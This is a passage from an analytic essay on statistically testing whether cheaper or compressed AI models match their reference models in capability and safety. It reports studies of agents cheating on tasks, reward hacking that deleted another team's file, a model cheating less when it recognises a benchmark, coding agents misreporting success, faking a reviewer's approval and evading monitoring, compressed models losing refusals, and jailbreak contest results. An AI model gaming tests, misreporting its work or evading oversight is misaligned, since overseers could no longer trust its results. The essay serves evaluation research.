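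The Code suggests such a comparison but does not require it. Its introduction says developers should consider the computing resources available when a model runs, and it lists scalability as a source of risk, but its condition on benchmark scores does not mention price. METR's template has a similar gap. It describes a dangerous level of hacking ability partly by whether attacks would cost no more than human experts, but measures it by whether a model can solve eight-hour challenges with 50% reliability. A cheap model with 10% reliability would fall far short of that threshold, although at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time.

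Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that cost twice as much. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts a similar argument based on Mythos, but only if Anthropic has confirmed that the lower price and higher speed do not change the conclusion. Whether they do may depend on the risk. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. If the gap in success rates is large enough, halving the price will not make up for it.

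### A reference model or a fixed threshold?

An evaluator can also test whether the substitute's ability is below a fixed threshold, such as one of Google's critical capability levels, rather than compare it with a reference model. Sampling error matters here too. A model that completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks scores 30%, but the upper end of its 90% interval is about 42%, so the test cannot rule out a true score of 40%.

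Nobody knows exactly at what benchmark score a catastrophe becomes likely, but expert testing and human trials can give a better idea of how dangerous one model is. A developer can do this expensive work on its most capable model, then use that model as a reference and run cheaper tests to check whether the others are less able. These comparisons remain useful after models pass a test's threshold. Recent frontier models have passed the highest thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to decide whether such models are too capable. It still used them to show that Sonnet 5 was behind Mythos 5.

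The main weakness of these claims is that any mistake about the reference model carries over to every model compared with it. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that Sonnet 5 would act in unintended ways as very low, partly because the evidence had changed little since its assessments of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In August, it raised its estimate of this risk for its models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. New tools or better prompts could likewise make an old reference model more dangerous than it was when the developer assessed it.

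Small increases in risk can also add up if each new model becomes the next reference, as losses do in bio-creep. The Code seems to limit this, because a reference released after July 2025 must have been through the full assessment, and the six-month rule treats any parts skipped for an exempt model as still to be done. But the Code does not explicitly bar an exempt model from becoming a reference.

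A fixed threshold stays the same when a new model appears, and it can apply to every developer. It is also the only option for a model that is more capable than any acceptable reference. But the level is hard to choose. Anthropic's 0.80 on the virology task is a reasonable warning sign, but a model at 0.79 is not meaningfully safer than one at 0.81. A threshold based on a single attempt would also not account for the danger of many cheap attempts, unless the developer sets it for a given budget.

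A fixed threshold should determine whether the danger is acceptable, and comparison with a reference should determine how much new testing a cheaper model needs. Vanschoren similarly proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or will work in high-risk fields. Reduced testing is reasonable when the reference is well below the limit and the substitute is clearly less able, including at equal spending. Once the reference has reached an alert threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash had for both cyberattacks and weapons, its successor should have its own full tests for those risks.

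## Claims that a cheaper model behaves as safely

A substitute may be no more capable of causing harm than the reference model but still more likely to do so. Safety-behaviour evaluations measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation, follows its instructions and finishes tasks without cheating. If an evaluator scores each model by its share of safe responses, the non-inferiority formulas apply unchanged, and the margin is the largest acceptable fall in that share.

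Ability scores can't replace these tests, partly because a model can raise its score by behaving badly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. On average the models passed 41.5% of them but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A substitute that looks up published solutions can therefore seem as able as a reference model that solves the exercises itself. Strict instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A prompt that reduces cheating in one model may not reduce it in the other, so a customer should compare the two under its own instructions.

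### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

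Across 20 models, the average share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's more expensive Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on average. The two Google models differ in more than price, so the difference in cheating can't be attributed to price alone. The prices below, from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

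| Model | Price | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 and 3.75 until the end of 2026, then 1.50 and 7.50 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 and 7.50 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 and 15.00 | 8.0% |

Neon costs four times as much as 3.8 Flash at the introductory price, but it also belongs to the next generation. Google released 3.8 Flash on 2 September (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*) and Neon on 18 November. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* describes Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in Neon's family, as the company's most capable reasoning model.

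From January, Hydrogen will cost the same as 3.8 Flash, but it cheated 44 points less often, so most of the 55-point gap between Flash and Neon probably reflects newer training rather than price. Replacing Neon with Hydrogen is the comparison that resembles an ordinary substitution. Hydrogen costs half as much as Neon and cheated more than twice as often.

Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, even with repeats. Claude Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 4.1%, but the interval for Opus ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the interval for Fable is about as wide and the errors are independent, the test can rule out only that Opus's rate is higher than Fable's by about 4 points or more, which would be about double Fable's rate.

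On a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus. Fable may have cheated less partly because it recognised traps. In one obvious trap, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). On less obvious tasks, Fable and Opus seemed to cheat about equally. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and chose this prompt change because it looked the most telling. If the effect is real, recognising tests makes a model look more honest than it is, so a substitute that doesn't recognise them will look worse than an equally honest reference model that does.

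Rates of misbehavior in tempting scenarios also don't predict rates in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed to have a reviewer's approval.

### Compressed copies that stop refusing

Compression can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests without changing the usual measures of quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in different number formats, for 51 combinations in all. In ten of the compressed copies, text quality held up or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of those ten were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, the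 two 4-bit methods discussed earlier. The 68-point drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

That quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely a text resembles a reference text, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on similarity scores than against relying on accuracy. The refusal losses look reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 regraded 11,470 of the responses and agreed with the original judge on 90% of them, and all ten copies stayed on the list.

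Milder compression changed the refusal rate measured by the judge much less, by at most 2.7 points across 16 copies in formats of roughly 5, 6 and 8 bits. The published losses are all multiples of 1/220, so the refusal test probably had about 220 prompts. With that many prompts and 5% churn, a 90% interval would extend about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. These formats are much safer choices than the 4-bit ones, but the data are too imprecise to show that they meet a 1-point margin.

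*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports changes in both directions in a single model, Qwen3-4B. Each figure in the table is a percentage based on 300 items.

| Measure | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complied with harmful requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Complied with deceptive requests | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness test | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
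| Accuracy on a social-bias test | 42.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Followed ordinary instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |

The plain 4-bit copy's 11-point rise on deceptive requests is too large to be explained by chance, even without pairing, but its 4-point rise on harmful requests could be due to chance. A separate run on 426 harmful requests, with a different judge, gave clearer evidence of a loss, with rates of 36% for the original and 44% for the copy. The judge also affects the absolute rates, since the original's was 15% in one run and 36% in the other.

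The steady truthfulness scores offer limited reassurance because the test has little assay sensitivity, meaning little ability to detect a real difference between models. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit compression cut the score on a coding test from 41% to 9%, yet the truthfulness score rose by 3 points.

The smaller model's results also show how a judge can mistake nonsense for compliance with a harmful request. After 4-bit compression, the model's measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, but 42% of its responses were highly repetitive. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the responses were both repetitive and marked as complying. One reply to a request for an insult just repeated that the model was "not insinuating" anything.

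Average bias scores can also hide changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased. Overall bias scores changed by less than 2%, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%.

The wider literature is similarly mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites findings that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves trustworthiness. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit compression, with no trick in the prompt. It also found that pruning 10% or 20% of a model's parameters destabilised its refusals. But *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning selected parameters made models safer. The compression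 method alone does not determine whether a model becomes more or less safe, so each compressed copy needs its own test.

If the prompts used for distillation contain no harmful requests, the student model has no refusals to imitate. An experiment described earlier found that students can pick up a teacher's value preferences from ordinary tasks, but that does not show that they also pick up its refusals. A student that has learned the teacher's careful tone may seem safe in a few sample conversations, so it needs as much safety testing as an unrelated model.

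### Failures too rare to see

Many safety failures are too rare to appear in a small test. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent prompt, the chance of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

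The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if the judge misses some failures. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. If a judge catches 60% of failures, finding none in 1,000 prompts gives an upper limit of about 0.5%.

If both models in a paired comparison behave safely on all 1,000 prompts, we can conclude that the substitute's failure rate is below about 0.3%. That is enough to show non-inferiority at a margin of 0.3 points, but not at 0.1. The usual formula is misleading here. Because churn is zero, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, so the substitute seems to pass at any margin.

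Suppose each model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and never on the same ones, so they disagree on 0.2%. The planning formula then requires about 12,400 prompts for a margin of 0.1 percentage points. Even that margin would let the substitute fail twice as often as the reference model.

Public refusal benchmarks are much smaller, and leading models score close to the maximum on those in HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts. If one model fails on 0.1% of such prompts and another fails on 1%, both would get perfect scores about a third of the time, so a tie near 100% doesn't rule out a tenfold difference in failure rates.

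### Margins on differences and on ratios

A margin of 0.1 percentage points allows the cheaper model to fail twice as often as the reference model if the reference fails on 0.1% of prompts. The same margin allows 11 times as many failures if the reference fails on 0.01% of prompts, but only 2% more if it fails on 5%. A ratio margin, such as "at most 1.5 times as many failures", allows the same relative increase whatever the reference model's failure rate.

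To test a ratio, the evaluator takes its natural logarithm. If the two models fail *x* and *y* times and never on the same prompt, the standard error of the logarithm is √(1/*x* + 1/*y*). For a substitute that is truly as safe as the reference model, 80% power then takes the following numbers:

| Largest acceptable ratio | Expected failures per model | Prompts if both fail on 2% | Prompts if both fail on 0.1% |
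| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 26 | 1,300 | 26,000 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 3,800 | 75,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,360 | 68,000 | 1.4 million |

Ruling out a doubling of a 0.1% rate takes about twice as many prompts as ruling out the equivalent increase of 0.1 percentage points, because the ratio depends on the reference model's rate, which is uncertain. Zhang's rate of 2% is easier to test, and a company with several thousand logged sessions per model could rule out a 50% increase.

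The added harm from switching models depends on the difference between their failure rates. Going from one failure in a million to two doubles the rate but adds little harm, while going from 10% to 15% could be a disaster even though the ratio is smaller. Ratios are more useful when the test prompts are much harder than real ones, because the ratio may change less with difficulty than the gap in percentage points does. The evaluator can then multiply the ratio from the test by the reference model's failure rate in real use to estimate the cheaper model's rate, and compare the increase with a margin in percentage points.

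### When users search for the failure

All these rates assume that nobody is searching for prompts that make the model fail, but attackers do. Suppose both models fail on 0.1% of ordinary prompts. The reference model's failures are scattered and hard to repeat, but the substitute fails whenever a request is written as a poem, as one in 1,000 is. Once somebody posts this trick online, anyone can get the substitute to answer almost any harmful request by writing it as a poem.

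Gray Swan's public contests show that a model can have a low average attack success rate and still be likely to fail under repeated attacks. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of breaking the hardest model at least once. In practice, the attacker's skill matters a good deal, since only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all.

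An earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, had a similar average success rate, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. But attackers broke nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts, according to Towards AI's *actual status of ai agents safety in short not good*. Comparing only whether attackers can ever break each model would therefore have shown little difference between them.

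Measuring the effort an attack takes is more informative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken.

For a substitution claim, attackers of similar skill should get the same time and money for each model, and should adapt their methods to each one. Replaying old attacks on both models takes less work but can bias the comparison in either direction. Attacks developed against the reference model will make the substitute look safer than it is, unless the developer has since trained the reference model to resist them, in which case they will make the reference model look safer than it is.

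The unit of analysis is then the attacker rather than the prompt, and skilled attackers are scarce. If 20 people attack each model and half succeed against each, the 90% interval for the difference in success rates is about ±26 percentage points. Few claims about worst-case behaviour can meet a narrow margin with a sample that small, so developers should publish the interval instead of describing the result as "equally robust".

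### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so it would pass any one-sided test of refusals. The evaluator therefore also needs a limit on over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests. Test sets for over-refusal contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

The AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, but it also followed fewer ordinary instructions (77.7% against 83.3%). Some of its apparent gain in safety may therefore be a loss of ability. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* likewise found that one of the rival methods it tested reduced unsafe answers but caused excessive refusals.

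Small increases in over-refusal affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, cutting compliance with them from 14.7% to 11.0% prevents 37 harmful answers, while a 2-point rise in wrongful refusals blocks about 20,000 legitimate requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how severe the harm is. A single combined safety score would hide the trade-off, so the substitute should have to pass separate tests for harmful compliance and over-refusal.

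### Should the rule for safety be stricter?

The strictest position is that no loss of safety is acceptable, so there should be no margin. Taken literally, this requires a superiority test, in which the substitute must be shown to be safer than the reference model, and one exactly as safe would pass only 5% of the time. Under a looser version, close to the EU rule described earlier, the substitute passes if it shows no more failures than the reference model. A less safe substitute is more likely to pass this version when the test is small. If the reference model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a substitute that fails twice as often would pass a 1,000-prompt test about 39% of the time, and an equally safe one only about 65%.

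A smaller margin keeps the logic of non-inferiority but requires more prompts. Halving the margin in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.05 points raises the requirement from 12,400 prompts to about 49,500. Keeping the original margin and lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% raises it to only about 20,100. Lowering the error rate is sensible when the harm is irreversible, because a substitute that is worse than the margin allows becomes less likely to pass by chance, but it doesn't correct a margin that was too generous.

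Another view is that safety needs no special rule if the cost of failures is estimated honestly. The break-even loss described earlier is the saving per request divided by the cost of a failure. If switching saves one cent per request and a severe failure does $1,000 of damage, the customer can accept one extra failure in 100,000 requests. The ordinary rule therefore produces a very strict margin. It also shows when testing is impractical, since at 0.2% churn this margin would take about 124 million prompts to test. The customer would then have to rely on other protection, such as a separate filter on the model's answers or a gradual introduction with close monitoring. As with the hospital helpline described earlier, the weakness is that the people who decide what a failure costs may not be the ones it harms.

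Strict rules can also keep a less safe model in use. Suppose the reference model behaves unsafely on 2.0% of prompts and the substitute on 1.5%, again with no prompts in common, and the company tests both on 2,000 prompts.

| Rule | Chance that the safer substitute passes |
| --- | --- |
| Non-inferior at 0.5 points, 5% error rate | 77% |
| Demonstrably safer, 5% error rate | 33% |
| Demonstrably safer, 1% error rate | 13% |

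Under the strictest of these rules, the company would keep the more dangerous model seven times out of eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as Hydrogen in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a customer who waited to switch until Hydrogen had passed every conceivable safety test would still be using Gemini in the meantime.

Demanding no loss on any kind of behaviour has a similar effect. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A customer who allowed no loss on any of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks could hardly ever switch developers.

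Some extra strictness is still justified where failures are severe, because a bad switch can do damage that a later correction won't undo. A margin based on how much harm a failure would do, with a 1% error rate for irreversible harms, seems better than no margin. Setting an absolute limit alongside the relative one also helps. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Such a limit applies to the current model as well as its replacement, so a company whose current model fails it cannot use the substitute's uncertain results to justify doing nothing.

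## What published claims report, and proposed rules

A buyer can run the tests described so far only if developers publish enough about their own tests. Singh checked whether developers do so when they claim that a compressed model is as good as its original. Singh fixed the audit's rules on 15 July 2026, before calculating any results, and then took every claim that met them from a set list of sources. The 17 claims came from seven research papers on compression methods, seven official model cards or announcements, and three pages about software for running models. One claim proved ineligible because the sentence recorded as a quotation did not appear in its source.

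### No margins and no item-level results

None of the 16 eligible sources declared a margin in advance. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave the measured loss as a number. Singh searched the full texts and found "margin" only in page-layout code and in the phrase "by a large margin". One vendor document explained that it set no limit because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

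Medical researchers state a margin much more often. Of the 113 non-inferiority trials that Gladstone and Vach found in four leading journals, 112 stated one. The comparison is biased in medicine's favor because their search selected trials that used the language of non-inferiority, but it shows that stating a margin can become routine.

None of the 16 sources released item-level results for the tasks behind its claim. Red Hat, a software company that publishes compressed models, released them for other tasks with three of its model cards. Without these results, outsiders can't count losses and gains. Singh estimates that the files would be only a few megabytes.

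For five claims, Singh could not assess whether the test was large enough. Meta's announcement of its quantized Llama models and the paper on a method called LLM.int8() presented their main evidence as charts without readable numbers. Two pages about vLLM, a program for running models, left out the original model's score. Singh's calculation worked only for right-or-wrong scoring, so Singh could not apply it to the AWQ paper, which based its claim on image captions scored with partial credit.

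### Most of the tests were large enough

The remaining 11 claims look considerably better. Ten had enough items for a 2-point margin, and Singh did not find any claim to be false. Having enough items means only that the test could have supported the claim. Without the item-level results, outsiders cannot check whether the compressed model would have passed.

The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items when Singh's formula required 2,010. That requirement assumes churn of 13.0%, a figure Singh took from similar public comparisons because no source reported its own churn. If churn were below 11.9%, 1,838 items would have been enough, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate had churn below that level. Singh therefore treats the result as a warning rather than a firm conclusion.

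These counts suit a non-inferiority claim. With the correction for equivalence described earlier, the ten larger tests still have enough items, but the GPTQ test becomes slightly too small even at the lower quartile of churn, where it would need about 1,890 items. The margin matters more. By Singh's formula and churn estimates, the same ten tests would be large enough at a margin of 1 point, but only six would be at half a point. Half a point seems a fair standard for a loss that a developer calls negligible, so the 2-point margin was lenient. Singh also added up the items from all the benchmarks behind a claim, so a test that was large enough overall could still have too few items from any single benchmark.

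### How one reading changed the count

Singh's count of undersized tests changed several times. Under the audit's rules, Singh would test each claim at a margin of 2 points and also at the claim's own margin "when it states one". At 2 points, Singh first found one undersized test out of 12. Singh then treated the largest loss each source reported as the claim's own margin, which raised the count to five. After ruling out the AWQ claim, Singh published a count of four. Ten days later, Singh withdrew this interpretation of the margin because no source had stated one, and the count returned to one, now out of 11.

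The mistaken reading would have held a source that reported a loss of 0.15 points to a margin of 0.15 points, which requires about 178 times as many items as a margin of 2 points. It also treated a measured result as a limit chosen in advance. A margin picked after seeing the results is worthless for much the same reason. Setting the rules beforehand did not prevent the error, but Singh had kept the original wording and dated each change, so readers can see that the correction removed the audit's most striking number.

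Singh's audit has other weaknesses. Singh worked alone, using two separate language-model sessions to extract the details of each claim and then settling their disagreements. The sessions could not copy each other, but they could easily have made the same mistakes. Red Hat published six of the 17 claims and five of the 11 that Singh could assess, all based on the same set of benchmarks. Singh excluded one of Red Hat's six cards because the comparison appeared only in a table, so an audit of sentences will miss claims that developers present only in tables. Singh does not claim that the 16 sources show how common these practices are.

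### Launch statements in 2026

The audit covered only compressed copies, but this year's four launch statements about smaller siblings, quoted in earlier sections, also contain no margin. Anthropic's statements about Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do not quantify the loss. The 5% that SiliconANGLE reported for GPT-5.4 mini is a measured result, like the numbers in six of Singh's sources.

Published benchmark scores are more informative than the slogans, but even a full table omits how often both models succeed on the same item. Readers therefore cannot calculate the churn or a paired interval from it.

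### Five lines for a report

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard. Medicine has a longer one, an extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines to non-inferiority and equivalence trials. The table lists Singh's lines beside the nearest items in the extension's 2012 version and shows how they apply to the GPTQ claim, using Singh's churn estimate.

| Singh's line | Nearest item in the CONSORT extension | What it would have added to the GPTQ claim |
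| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare a margin | The margin and the reason for choosing it | A standard for judging 1,838 items: enough at 3 points, borderline at 2, far too few at 1 |
| Run the paired test at that margin | Whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided | A pass at 2 points if the measured loss was below about 0.6 points |
| Report churn beside the net difference | None | The real churn in place of an estimate |
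| Compare the number of items with the number required | Whether the sample size calculation used the margin | A clear statement of whether the test was large enough |
| Release item-level results | None | A way for outsiders to check the other four |

CONSORT has no checklist item for churn because each patient usually receives only one treatment, so nobody can count the patients who would have done well on one drug and badly on the other.

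Under the extension, investigators should also state whether their patients and reference treatment resemble those in the trials that first showed the treatment to work. This is meant to guard against a trial in which the reference treatment was not working properly. Singh's lines include no such check, so a developer could follow all five on a benchmark so easy that any model would pass. A sixth line should therefore require evidence that the test can reveal a loss, such as the result for a model already known to be worse.

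Singh's own worked example, which compares GPTQ and AWQ copies of one model, doesn't quite meet the standard. It reports a margin, the churn, the required number of items and the item-level results. But for the second line it gives a 95% interval, from −2.24 to 1.34 points, instead of the 90% interval that an equivalence test at the 5% level would use, and it doesn't report a test result.

The last line has the best evidence behind it, some of it from Singh's own mistakes. When Singh recalculated ten of the public comparisons from the raw files, all 262 values matched, but the check showed that the software had wrongly dropped 552 other comparisons. Restoring them raised the share of older copies with a detectable difference from 17.5% to 26.5%. The raw files also showed that the leaderboard had tested the original and the copy on entirely different items in 36 comparisons, and neither this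 problem nor the dropped comparisons could have been found from the overall scores.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to publish advice on testing AI models, mostly about how to run a test well. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", which is close to Singh's fifth line. The draft also has sections on uncertainty and qualifying claims.

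The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Suppose two models each succeed 80% of the time, so that a non-inferiority test on average scores would treat them as interchangeable. One always fails the same fifth of the tasks, and the other fails one attempt in five on every task. A customer can send the first model's weak tasks elsewhere, but can't avoid the second model's failures this way because they can occur on any task.

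A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, applies more directly to comparisons between models. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not the second, because the estimate of the second also includes error from the choice of questions. A customer's requests are new questions, so a substitution claim should normally use the second measure, and the developer should state which one it used.

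The distinction also shows how best to use a testing budget. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An evaluator would gain more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating runs on the fallacy task.

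In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking statistical power, avoiding saturated benchmarks and comparing automated marks with human ones. Evaluators should always mark the models by the same criteria, but may give them different prompts if the aim is to find out what each can do. For a substitution claim, the choice of prompts depends on whether the customer will rewrite its prompts after switching.

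The network excludes the interpretation of results from its advice, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still need a margin that defines when two scores are close enough.

### Do sponsors get the result they want?

Medical trials give some idea of how often a seller's own tests favour its product. Gladstone and Vach studied 174 trials, 121 of them sponsored by industry. The investigators concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior in 134 of the 174 trials and superior in another 16, or 86% in total. Gladstone and Vach do not divide these results by sponsor, but even if industry sponsored all 24 of the remaining trials, 80% of its trials favoured the new treatment, which is usually the sponsor's own.

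That rate doesn't prove bias, because investigators often plan for a power of 80% or 90%, and trials of drugs that are as good as the old ones should succeed about that often. But a wide margin produces the same success rate with worse drugs. In the middle scenario described earlier, where 69% of new treatments are worse than the old one, 64% of the trials had declared margins so wide that a treatment that passed was more likely than not to be worse.

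AI developers can also run a comparison privately and mention it only if it goes well. Gladstone and Vach took some of their trials from public registers to reduce this kind of selection. A register of model comparisons would serve the same purpose, provided developers entered each comparison before running it.

### Objections to the rules

Cost is a weak objection for compressed copies tested on ordinary benchmarks. Ten of Singh's 11 assessable claims already had enough items for a 2-point margin, so the extra work would have been mostly in the reporting. The objection is much stronger for long tasks done by AI agents. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, and at that size, with 10% churn, a non-inferiority test has 80% power only at a margin of about 5 points. A developer who can't afford more tasks should publish the interval and avoid the word "matches".

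If developers publish test items, later models may learn the answers in training, and a newer substitute could then beat an older reference model on questions it had already seen. Developers can avoid much of this problem by releasing only each item's number and whether each model got it right. Readers can calculate churn, the net difference and the interval from those marks, but an outside auditor would need to see the full answers to check the marking.

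An independent body could also keep the test questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If such a programme published paired results, buyers could compare a substitute with its reference model without seeing the questions.

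A developer can also satisfy all five lines and choose a margin that is easy to pass. No reporting rule can prevent this, which is another reason to publish the interval and the item-level results.

A harder objection to answer is that a pass or fail verdict can mislead someone choosing between two models, who needs an estimate of the loss to weigh against the saving. Suppose the interval for the loss runs from 1.6 to 1.9 points for one substitute and from −0.4 to 2.1 for another. At a 2-point margin, the first passes and the second fails, although the second is probably the better model. A buyer comparing these two should use the intervals and ignore the verdicts. A verdict is still useful when a developer advertises that a cheaper model "matches" a more expensive one. The developer is then claiming that the loss is small, and readers need to know how small and whether the test could have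 shown otherwise.
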